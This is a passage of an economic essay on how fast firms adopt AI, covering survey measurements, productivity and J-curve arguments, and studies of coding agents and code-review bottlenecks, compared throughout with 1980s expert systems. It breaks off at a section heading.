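The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023, in a survey it runs every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%.

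With the broader question, use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the bureau's results. Then the wording changed again. An executive order now requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that the survey adopted the term on 19 October. The two readings since then are 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many firms.

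If every firm will eventually use AI, the logistic curve's steepness, b, is about 0.5 for both the old question and the broader one. Going from 10% to 90% of firms would then take almost nine years, a little longer than subsidised health records took and less than the 12 years cars took to replace horses. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that among British firms with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, which also gives a b of 0.5. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI around the start of 2029. The 100% ceiling is still a guess, and the recent American figures would fit a ceiling of half of all firms almost as well, with b at about 0.7.

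The Census Bureau's figures measure current use better than any count of expert systems from the 1980s, because the Bureau asks firms about their AI use in the last two weeks. A firm that gives up on AI drops out of the count, whereas the 1980s lists still included abandoned expert systems.

Firms have also become good at predicting their own adoption, at least over six months. According to TechInformed's account of a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, firms in late 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

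Large firms use AI more than small ones. By Willison's averages of the Census results to early October, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, worry that it will widen the productivity gap between large and small firms. But the adoption gap is hardly widening. They put it at 20 percentage points between the largest and smallest British firms in 2025, and it was 21 points in the ONS figures for June 2026.

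Coyle and colleagues also tested whether good management leads to adoption. They used a British survey that scores firms on how they solve problems, track performance, set targets, and train and promote staff. Firms with higher scores in 2020 were more likely to use AI in 2023, after allowing for size, industry, age and region. The link was stronger for AI than for cloud computing, robotics or specialised software. AI use in 2023 can't have caused good management in 2020, but something else, such as an ambitious owner, might explain both.

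In the same sample, 8.6% of firms used AI in 2023, and 9.2% had tested it but not adopted it. For cloud computing, the figures were 75.1% and 5.3%. Many firms evidently stopped after a demonstration, as many buyers of expert systems had.

### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys taken within weeks of each other at the end of 2025 gave very different figures for AI adoption in the United States. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of them. The table adds a weighted Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

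| What the figure counts | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | Firms, for the Census Bureau | 18% |
| The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | Firms, for the Census Bureau | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Workers | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses language models | Executives, for the Atlanta Fed | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI | Executives, for the Atlanta Fed | 78% |

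Allen thinks weighting is the main reason for the differences. In a firm-weighted figure, a corner shop counts as much as a hospital chain. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of the workforce. But weighting the Census results by employment raises them only from 18% to 32%, closing 14 of the 60 percentage points between the top and bottom rows.

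Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the questions are worded. The Census Bureau asks firms for a yes or no on whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The Atlanta Fed asks executives which technologies their firm currently uses from a list that includes text generation, image creation, data processing and robotics. A list reminds people of things they would not have thought of as AI. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, the reported rate of AI use among manufacturers rose from about 5% to about 12%. Allen adds that senior executives may now feel some pressure to say that their firms use AI.

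Staff may also use AI without their employer's knowledge. In Britain, 55% of employees told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms reported using it. Firm size can't explain this gap, because only 49% of the largest firms reported using AI. Even if everybody worked for one of those firms, and everybody at an AI-using firm used it, the employee figure would be only 49%. Some of the gap comes from people using AI for education and from the employee figure including the self-employed. Much of the rest is probably people using their own chatbot accounts, which their managers don't know about or don't count. Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major cause of the disagreement in America, since executives there report such high rates.

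Commercial figures are higher than the Census figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, and data from the payments company Ramp showing that 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. McKinsey's respondents are disproportionately from very large companies, and Ramp's figure includes unused subscriptions and misses free tools. The Census figure is therefore the better measure of the share of firms using AI.

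### How much of the work

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best international evidence on how much firms use AI. It draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI. Among the executives, 28% did not use it in a typical week, 41% used it for up to an hour and 7% used it for more than five hours. They averaged 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. American employees asked the same question averaged about 1.8 hours.

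Average use among British executives, at least, rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. But regular use is still much less common than occasional use. In the American survey of workers, 41% used generative AI for their job in November 2025, while 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

In June 2026 only 10% of the British firms that used AI said they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all firms with ten or more employees. ONS figures also show that the average number of types of AI adopted by firms using it rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in almost three years. Among firms using AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees said they used it extensively, against 9% of those with 250 or more, though the large firms were also more often unsure.

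AI companies can see how customers use their models. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the share of conversations in which users gave Anthropic's model Claude a whole task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% around the start of 2025 to 39% that August. Businesses that connected their own software to Claude delegated much more to it, with 77% of their uses automating a task, compared with about half in the chat app. These figures cover only one company's customers, and over a third of the chat use was for programming. The data also don't measure what share of a firm's work Claude does.

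The business customers were not very sensitive to price, and the tasks they automated most tended to cost more than the others. Appel and colleagues suspect the harder problem is giving the model the right information, which for some firms will mean expensive work on their data and organisation. Expert systems had this problem too, when users had to retype data their company already held.

### Personal computers and the internet

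AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Appel and colleagues note that the first mass-market personal computer appeared in 1981, but most American homes did not have one for another 20 years. The internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. If 1% of homes had a personal computer in 1981, the logistic growth rate b was about 0.23. AI use at work doubled from 20% to 40% of employees in two years, which implies a b of about 0.5.

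Much of the difference comes from what people already owned. A household in 1985 had to buy a computer, find a desk for it and learn to use it. An office worker in 2023 already had a computer and an internet connection, and the chatbot was free. The comparison therefore shows that earlier technologies made AI easy to access, but not that firms reorganise any faster than they used to.

The measures also differ. A family that had bought a computer had spent a lot of money on it, while a worker counts as an AI user after asking a chatbot one question. Counting only the 12% who used generative AI every day would make its spread look much less exceptional, although a fair comparison would also need the share of people who used computers every day in the early years. The starting dates are debatable too, since AI's spread is usually dated from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when banks had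 already been using machine learning for thirty years.

In 1987, six years after that first mass-market computer, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Only four years after ChatGPT, AI's weak effect on the statistics so far is about what the history of computers would lead one to expect, but it is also what one would expect if AI were never going to have much effect.

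### What firms say has changed

In the survey of executives, 89% said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. Yotzov and colleagues, who measured productivity as sales per employee, estimate an average gain of 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1% a year. That is not far above Acemoglu's forecast of 0.064% a year, although his figure is for total factor productivity.

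The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, an annual rate about seven times Acemoglu's, and to cut employment by 0.7%, while their employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives forecast their own sales and staffing well a year ahead. That is a reason to take their expectations seriously, but they have no such record of forecasting AI's effects.

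The average also depends on a guess about the size of the largest gains. Executives picked from five options, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a gain of "more than 5%" as 7.5%. Only 12% of firms expected a gain that large, but they account for well over half of the average. If those firms gained 20%, the average would be about 2.9% instead of 1.4%. The survey would therefore understate the gains if AI transformed a few firms and left the others alone, which is roughly what happened with expert systems.

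In a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Since about 18% of firms were using AI, at least three-quarters of the users reported no change. Two years earlier, 94.6% of firms had reported no change. The 5.4% that reported a change slightly exceeded the share of firms then using AI, so some of the answers must have been guesses.

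British firms are a little more likely to report cuts. Among those using AI to improve their operations, 6% said AI had reduced their headcount and 1% said AI had increased it.

Managers complain that individuals' gains from AI don't show up in company results. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, describes a dinner for human resources executives at which one recalled inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. A workplace consultant told Peck that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. Those decisions are now the bottleneck. Banks were holding back because they might be liable if an AI agent bought something a customer didn't want.

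### The productivity J-curve

In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered a plausible explanation for why a useful technology might show no gains at first, or even losses. They called it the productivity J-curve. Much of the investment that accompanies a new technology, such as training and new procedures, goes unrecorded. Statisticians count a new warehouse as output, but when a firm's staff spend a month redesigning how it handles orders, statisticians count their hours as an input and don't count the new procedure as output. Measured productivity therefore falls. Later the new procedure raises sales, and because nobody recorded it as capital, measured productivity rises by more than it should.

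In symbols,

measured growth = true growth − (I/Y) × g_I + (R/Y) × g_K

Y is measured output and I is the year's unrecorded investment. R is the income earned by all the unrecorded capital built up so far. The growth rates of that investment and that capital are g_I and g_K.

If firms raise their unrecorded spending on reorganisation from 1% of output to 2% in one year, I/Y is 1%, g_I is 100%, and measured productivity growth is a full percentage point too low. If they then hold the spending at 2%, this first correction disappears. After some years, the procedures they have accumulated might be worth a tenth of output. If those procedures earn 20% a year, R/Y is 2%, and if they are growing by 10% a year, measured growth is 0.2 points too high, so measured productivity recovers much more slowly than it fell.

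The trouble with the J-curve is that it can excuse any disappointing technology. Firms spent heavily on training and knowledge engineers for expert systems, and in most cases the later rise never came. Several kinds of data could tell an early J-curve from no effect at all:

- **Hours spent on reorganisation.** If firms recorded the time their staff spent on training and redesigning work, statisticians could add its value to output. Under a J-curve, productivity corrected in this way would rise while the ordinary measure was still flat. If AI had no effect, both would stay flat.
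- **Date of adoption.** Firms that started in 2023 should by now be doing better than similar firms that started in 2026. The Census Bureau draws a new sample every year, which makes such firms hard to follow, but Yotzov and colleagues plan to question their panels twice a year.
- **Reorganisation against subscription.** A J-curve implies that firms which redesigned their work will gain, and that firms which only bought subscriptions will not.

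The existing surveys show no dip in productivity. In all four countries, more executives reported gains than losses. However, an executive whose firm had lost 1% while it reorganised would probably have ticked "no impact", so the surveys could easily have missed a modest dip. It may also be that most firms have not begun to reorganise, since people who use AI for an hour or two a week have little reason to change how they work.

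### National productivity and the Federal Reserve

Peck reports that overall American productivity figures do not yet clearly show an effect from AI. Company accounts do not clearly show one either. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at large American companies in the S&P 500 index, excluding the seven biggest technology firms. This is weaker evidence than his phrase "zero financial payoff" suggests, because nobody knows what the figures would have been without AI.

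Even a successful technology may raise growth only for a while. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity once as they spread, from inventions like the electric dynamo, which keep prompting other innovations, and the microscope, which makes research more efficient. They think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but expect it to take a long time to work its way into the economy. In *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, Rugaber (2026) reports that Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh made a similar case for AI's effect on research when he opened a conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Warsh said AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average, but warned that disappointing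 returns on AI investment could cause a slowdown.

The people Fed chairman Warsh had invited disagreed about what was holding AI back. Economists told him that AI use was "wide but shallow" and that firms, not the technology, set the pace of adoption (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026). Technology executives described major productivity gains, and the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's effect on the economy (Brown, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, 2026). Both groups may be describing what they see, since software companies have changed how they work far more than most of their customers have.

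The Census figures give the economists some support. AI models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, yet the number of firms using them grew at about the same rate, with b close to 0.5. If model quality had determined how fast firms adopted AI, that rate should have risen. But the number of firms using AI would hardly change if those already using it began to give it ten times as much work, and the surveys of how heavily firms use AI are too new to show whether that has started.

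## Would AI agents remove the bottlenecks that slowed earlier systems?

AI agents can use software and other tools to carry out multi-step tasks, so they could in principle do much of the integration work that expert systems left to their buyers. Software development is the best place to check this, because agents are most capable there and companies record almost everything their programmers do. Firms that adopt coding agents produce much more code but only a little more finished software, largely because people still have to check the code.

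### Agents as new employees

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the optimistic view its best-known phrase in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, is onboarded like any new employee, messages its colleagues and uses their software. If that works, most of the integration cost disappears. An agent as capable as a new accountant would cope with messy spreadsheets and unwritten habits just as the accountant does, so the company would not have to tidy anything up first.

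The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismissed talk of slow diffusion as "cope for missing capabilities". He argued that a model as capable as a human employee would be much easier to take on than a person, because it could read all the company's messages and files within minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, since an employer can't easily tell in advance who is good, whereas every copy of a proven model is the same. Companies hire people all the time despite that risk. Patel reasoned that they would rush to buy AI if it were as good as those people, and concluded that the models could not yet do the jobs.

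This argument combines a claim about the future with a claim about the present, and either could be true without the other. Agents might eventually onboard themselves even if regulation and habit explain much of today's slow adoption. Alternatively, today's models might lack an important ability, but firms might still take decades to reorganise after a model gains it.

Patel suggests that the missing ability is learning on the job. A new employee takes correction and improves for months, while a model starts each task with the abilities its developer gave it, and rewriting its instructions is a poor substitute. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, expected this to hold AI back less than Patel did. One possible answer is specialisation. A company that sells legal software can train a general model further on legal work, which benefits all its customers,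 though the model still won't know the habits of a particular law firm. Expert systems couldn't learn either, so each had a permanent running cost, and this part of Patel's argument fits the record of the 1980s well.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed with part of this when Patel interviewed him in early 2026. According to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he thought adoption was fast but not infinitely fast, because a vendor still has to do a lot of selling inside each customer. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and reached $9–10 billion in 2025, and he guessed that growth would start to level off during 2026. Amodei has a commercial interest in telling investors that his models need only time to bring in more revenue. But he disagreed that customers would adopt a good enough model at once, even though he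 also had an obvious reason to agree.

His revenue figures offer some evidence on whether firms that already use AI are giving it much more work, a question the Census Bureau's surveys left open. Tenfold growth a year corresponds to a b of about 2.3 on the early part of a logistic curve, compared with about 0.5 for the number of American firms using AI. Some of Anthropic's growth must have come from customers who left its rivals, and a small company can grow faster than its market. Even so, spending on AI seems to have risen several times faster than the number of firms that use it.

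### Limits that better models would not lift

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people and institutions limit how fast AI is adopted, however capable the models become. In May 2026 they again listed the bottlenecks as building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation. They confined the argument to economic effects. An attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse.

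*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts summary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, sets out their reasoning. An AI system can improve very quickly when it can practise without the outside world. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken two decades because the company had to test each improvement on public roads. Most valuable work resembles driving more than chess. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an agent that reads every document will still miss it. Trials on people and organisations also place burdens on society that no increase in intelligence removes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what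 AI does.

*Lab vs. Life* gives two reasons why bottlenecks might not slow AI as they slowed earlier systems. AI may be flexible enough to adapt to a job, whereas employers had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. Or a few adopters may ignore the obstacles and beat the firms that respect them, as Uber did with taxi laws. The second argument is harder to answer because it doesn't require agents to remove any bottleneck. It requires only a few firms without the bottleneck and customers who can switch to them, which is easier to imagine in advertising than in hospitals.

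A survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues gives Narayanan and Kapoor less support than it seems to. Its median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the survey and says that full automation also requires economic deployment, which would make the 69-year gap a forecast of very slow diffusion. But both survey questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the gap probably arises because people answer differently when asked about tasks than when asked about occupations.

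### What happened when software firms adopted agents

If missing capability alone explained slow adoption, output should rise almost in step with capability where the models are strongest. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best test so far, using data from Jellyfish, whose software lets firms track their engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events from 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, progress on tasks in the project-tracking program Jira, and calendar meetings.

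The firms adopted AI at different times, which allows a comparison called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and a similar firm adopts them in September. If output rises by 25% at the early firm between February and August and by 5% at the late one, the estimated effect of agents is 20 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if output at the two firms would otherwise have grown at similar rates. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and pilots has little to do with how fast it is growing. The estimate would be too high if firms that were about to expand rushed their approvals.

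Chen and Stratton separate assistants, which suggest code as a person works, from agents, which complete longer tasks semi-autonomously. Their measures include pull requests, which are batches of code submitted for colleagues to review, and resolved Jira tasks, which count work only once the code is in use. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the November revision, which covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and runs to August 2026.

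| Change after a firm adopts | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% | +35.7% |
| Tasks resolved | Close to zero | Small, and 12% at most | +13.7%, borderline |

In the November version, finished work rose just over a third as much as pull requests did. Chen and Stratton also checked whether the tasks had become larger, which would have hidden some of the gain. They trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and the average prediction did not change.

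Estimates of how much agents increase finished work have risen. Jellyfish reported that a preliminary version, released in January 2026, found no significant increase in features shipped. By August the results ruled out an increase above 12%, and in November the central estimate was 13.7%. The new data covered five more months of agent use, during which agents improved, but the sample also changed from 718 firms to 655, so it is unclear which of these raised the estimate. Either way, the August result no longer supports the claim that agents leave a firm's output unchanged.

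The extra code had to wait for review. After firms adopted agents, the time from submitting a pull request to getting approval rose by 56.1%. Code waited 59.9% longer for a review to begin, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change and, according to the August version, sent back a larger share of the code for revision. Chen and Stratton therefore built a model in which AI increases the amount of code and affects its quality, so reviewers have more work and the work is harder.

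Labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by an estimated 43.4%. If those figures measure hours, the hours of review per pull request rose by only about 6%, because the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%. Most of the delay would then come from each reviewer having more requests open at once, and only a little from closer reading.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review keeps its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then stops growing, but if review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The weak-link formula, 1 / (1 − s), gives the same 57.8% ceiling when AI does about 37% of the work instantly and none of the rest. The simulation does not predict which of the two will happen, so it is better evidence of how much review speed matters than of how much software output will grow.

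Employment had not clearly changed by March 2026. The August version rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but its estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as 13.8%.

The paper's main weakness is its sample because, as Woodruff notes, a company that pays to analyse its engineers is presumably more disciplined than average. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, but the paper has no data on outages, which are what customers notice.

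### From code to products that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern with a different method. They matched over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use and followed them as they adopted three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

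These gains in coding are far larger than the 20% increase in commits, or saved changes to code, that Chen and Stratton found for August. Much of the difference arises because Chen and Stratton count everybody at a firm that has adopted agents, including staff who never open them, while Demirer and colleagues follow people who chose to use the tools. Demirer and colleagues also add together the effects of three generations of tools. The firm-level figure is the better guide to what a company gets when it buys agents, while the individual figure better shows what a keen user can do with them.

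Even the 30% may overstate the benefit to customers. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the number of new apps in four popular app stores has risen broadly since early 2025, when coding agents became generally available. Downloads and reviews have not risen with it. Many of the new apps apparently have few or no users, as one would expect if writing an app was never the main obstacle to finding customers.

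*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a large company where management ordered developers to double their output with AI, measured by merged pull requests. The gain came ten months later, probably a longer wait than managers had hoped for. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience, to 1.5 times the earlier level. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the keenest may have improved for other reasons too.

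Reviewers at that company handled about twice as many pull requests each. Automated review soon covered more code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. At Chen and Stratton's firms, by contrast, review became slower and reviewers commented more. The first company likely differed because it judged success by merged pull requests, which gave its reviewers a strong reason to clear the queue. Its reverts (changes that developers had to undo) and later fixes stayed flat, so the quicker approvals had not yet done visible harm.

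Some of the laxer reviewing may not be due to agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers who had started working with agents to 228 whose projects showed no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. That could be a general trend in software, though the comparison group may also have been using AI in ways that left no trace. The one large effect of agents was that developers wrote 76.8% longer descriptions of their changes. They also tested slightly more and put as much effort into coding as before.

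Randomised evidence is older and less favourable. In early 2025 the evaluator METR asked 16 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Fortune reported that developers spent much of the time cleaning up the AI's code to fit the project, and that some lost time writing prompts or waiting for results. The tools have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current agents, but it is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

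Tests on whole paid jobs are out of date for the same reason. For the Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave agents 240 freelance projects that people had already been paid to do. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Agents available in late 2026 can work for far longer without help, so this result is now mainly a baseline for later tests.

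### Which of the seven bottlenecks did agents remove?

Seven bottlenecks slowed early expert systems: capturing knowledge, connecting data, maintenance, checking output, user acceptance, authority and liability, and reorganising work. Most of the evidence on how agents change these bottlenecks comes from software firms, so it probably overstates how much agents would help hospitals or insurers.

**Capturing knowledge** now takes much less work. Knowledge engineers had to draw every rule out of a specialist, whereas a coding agent can already program and needs only instructions on local practice. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) studied 441 software projects, some of which kept written instructions for AI tools alongside their code. Agents sped up development with or without these instructions, increasing commits by 28–38%. But in projects that used agents as their first AI tool, a standard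 measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% without instructions and 27% with them. More careful developers may explain the smaller rise in projects with instructions.

Longer tasks still take a lot of explaining. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not made clear how much its staff intervened. They accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But someone still had to work out what the prompt should ask for, which is close to what a knowledge engineer did.

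**Connecting data** has almost stopped being a problem for programmers. Their code is already text in a shared store that records every change, so an agent can start reading it at once. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found at least one trace of coding agents in about 22% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026, roughly a year after rapid growth began. Because one trace was enough to count a project, the figure again measures adoption, not how much each project used agents.

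The evidence from office work is more mixed. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial in 2023 and 2024 at 56 large firms, where Microsoft put an AI assistant inside the email, document and meeting programs that staff already used. They spent less time on email but no less time in meetings. Workers can change how they handle email without asking anyone, but shortening a meeting requires everyone's agreement. The assistant had solved the data problem, but workers still had to coordinate with colleagues. It was not an agent, and an agent that attended the meetings might do better.

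**Maintenance** is now a larger burden for code than for agents' instruction files. Digital revised about half of XCON's rules every year, but *A Few Pages of Markdown* found that developers never changed 73.8% of their instruction files after adding them. This neglect probably matters less than it did for expert systems, which had only their knowledge base, because an agent also reads the current code and can notice some of what has changed. But if agents write 44% more lines of code, somebody has to keep those lines working, and they tend to be harder to follow. Agents can do some of that maintenance too, but the studies so far are too short to show whether they keep up.

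**Checking output** has become harder. An expert system gave one answer at a time to a person who had asked for it, whereas a team of agents can produce more in an afternoon than its owner can read in a week. About 79% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's November sample had adopted AI code review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

**User acceptance** is a smaller obstacle, at least among programmers. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language gives its user more control than most expert systems did. Outside programming, this is less clear. Peck reports that Anthropic, in its filing to go public, listed "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth, and a recruiter told her that some companies were replacing 20–30% of their executives because those executives could not adapt. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact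 of AI on productivity?*, suspects that more skilled and experienced workers are more likely to adopt AI. At Digital, the stronger salespeople adopted XSEL first. If Imas is right, experiments that give everyone AI will overstate how much it helps weaker workers in practice.

Authority and liability still decide when many firms start. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026) links the dates when GitHub reviewed its customers' contracts to the dates when those customers adopted its Copilot assistant. It compares firms with early and late reviews, a method that works only because the review date affects when a firm adopts the tool. A better tool would not make the review happen sooner. Jellyfish also suspects that companies use AI on bug backlogs and maintenance because mistakes there do little harm, and keep it away from the features that earn money.

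**Reorganising work** has begun in software firms but hardly anywhere else. The firms Chen and Stratton studied moved labour from coding to review, and Demirer recommends smaller teams with more people releasing and maintaining products. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms' use of AI was shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions, with little of the capital investment that came with earlier technologies. Electric motors became profitable through a much larger change, the rebuilding of factories.

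| Bottleneck | Expert systems | Agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing knowledge | Engineers drew out rules over person-years | Much smaller | Code grew half as much harder to follow where projects wrote instructions (*A Few Pages of Markdown*) |
| Connecting data | Users retyped data their firm already held | Nearly gone in programming, uncertain elsewhere | Traces of agents in about 22% of GitHub projects (*Agentic Much?*) |
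| Maintenance | Staff revised rules for as long as the system ran | Moves from the instructions to the code | Developers never revised 73.8% of instruction files (*A Few Pages of Markdown*) |
| Checking output | Wrong answers looked like right ones | Larger | Approval takes 56.1% longer (Chen and Stratton) |
| User acceptance | Users avoided systems that took away control | Smaller among programmers | Output 1.5 times as high after months of use (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*) |
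| Authority and liability | Some managers refused to allow the software | Much the same | Contract dates shift adoption (*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*) |
| Reorganising work | Gains needed changes in the plant | Much the same | Most firms only buy subscriptions (Baslandze and colleagues) |

### Checking, permission and responsibility

Agents mainly save firms the work of collecting knowledge and connecting data, which expert systems required. Firms still have to decide whether the result is good enough, allow the system to act on it, and take responsibility if it goes wrong. Better models help more with judging the result than with granting permission or taking responsibility.

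A firm can't easily solve the checking problem by hiring. In Chen and Stratton's November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Reviewing capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of a system, and people mostly learn that by writing it. If agents write most of the new code, in a few years fewer people will know it well enough to review it. Employers in the 1980s had a similar difficulty, since the specialists whose knowledge they most needed were the ones they could least spare.

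Under the missing-capability argument, this bottleneck is temporary because AI will learn to review code as well as people do. Demirer told Eastwood that AI can resolve bottlenecks unless they depend on technical or institutional knowledge. The argument is plausible for ordinary code, where tests catch many faults quickly. At the company with the order to double its output, automated review has already overtaken human review, and reverts did not rise. The argument is weaker where mistakes take years to appear. Mammography software spread to most American clinics before anyone learned that it did not help find more cancers.

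Woodruff points out that a firm can shorten its review queue by improving review, with smaller changes and clearer tests, or by approving more code unread. Both reduce time to approval, so a manager who tracks only that number can't tell which has happened.

Getting permission would remain a problem even if review were perfect. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer said that after AI-generated changes caused outages, their company began requiring senior approval for any code written by AI. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that companies that fear liability for an agent's mistakes are halting their projects.

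Patel's comparison with hiring is weakest here. An employer who hires a stranger relies on references, professional licences, a probation period and the ability to fire the stranger or take them to court. None of these yet works for an agent. Copying a proven model removes the uncertainty of hiring, but it also removes the safety of having different people. If one of a bank's hundred clerks misunderstands a rule, about 1% of the cases involving that rule are wrong. If the bank uses a hundred copies of one model and the model misunderstands the rule, all of those cases are wrong. It therefore makes sense to vet the model for longer than a clerk.

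Contracts can change who is responsible for an AI agent's mistakes. Mortgage lenders automated underwriting partly because the buyers of their loans took on most of the risk of default. An AI company that agreed to pay for its agents' mistakes would give its customers similar assurance. But it would have to be confident in its agents, since it would be paying for the mistakes of every copy.

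## Which AI forecasts can the expert-system record test?

Nobody can yet score most forecasts about AI, because the years they describe have not arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses, since without them it is hard to tell whose methods work. The 1980s forecasts for expert systems have resolved, and those about revenue were mostly far too high. This record can test today's forecasts only if expert systems belong in the reference class for current AI, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a starting estimate.

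A forecaster can find a reference class to support almost any answer. The average diffusion time across Grübler's 265 cases was 41 years, but card-fraud detection took a little over six. Expert systems reached most large American companies within about a decade, but by then their owners had dropped most of the early ones. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about how technology develops over time, and much less about technical facts. They mention the historian Henry Adams, who used coal as his reference class. He started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

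### Hanson's case for ignoring the details

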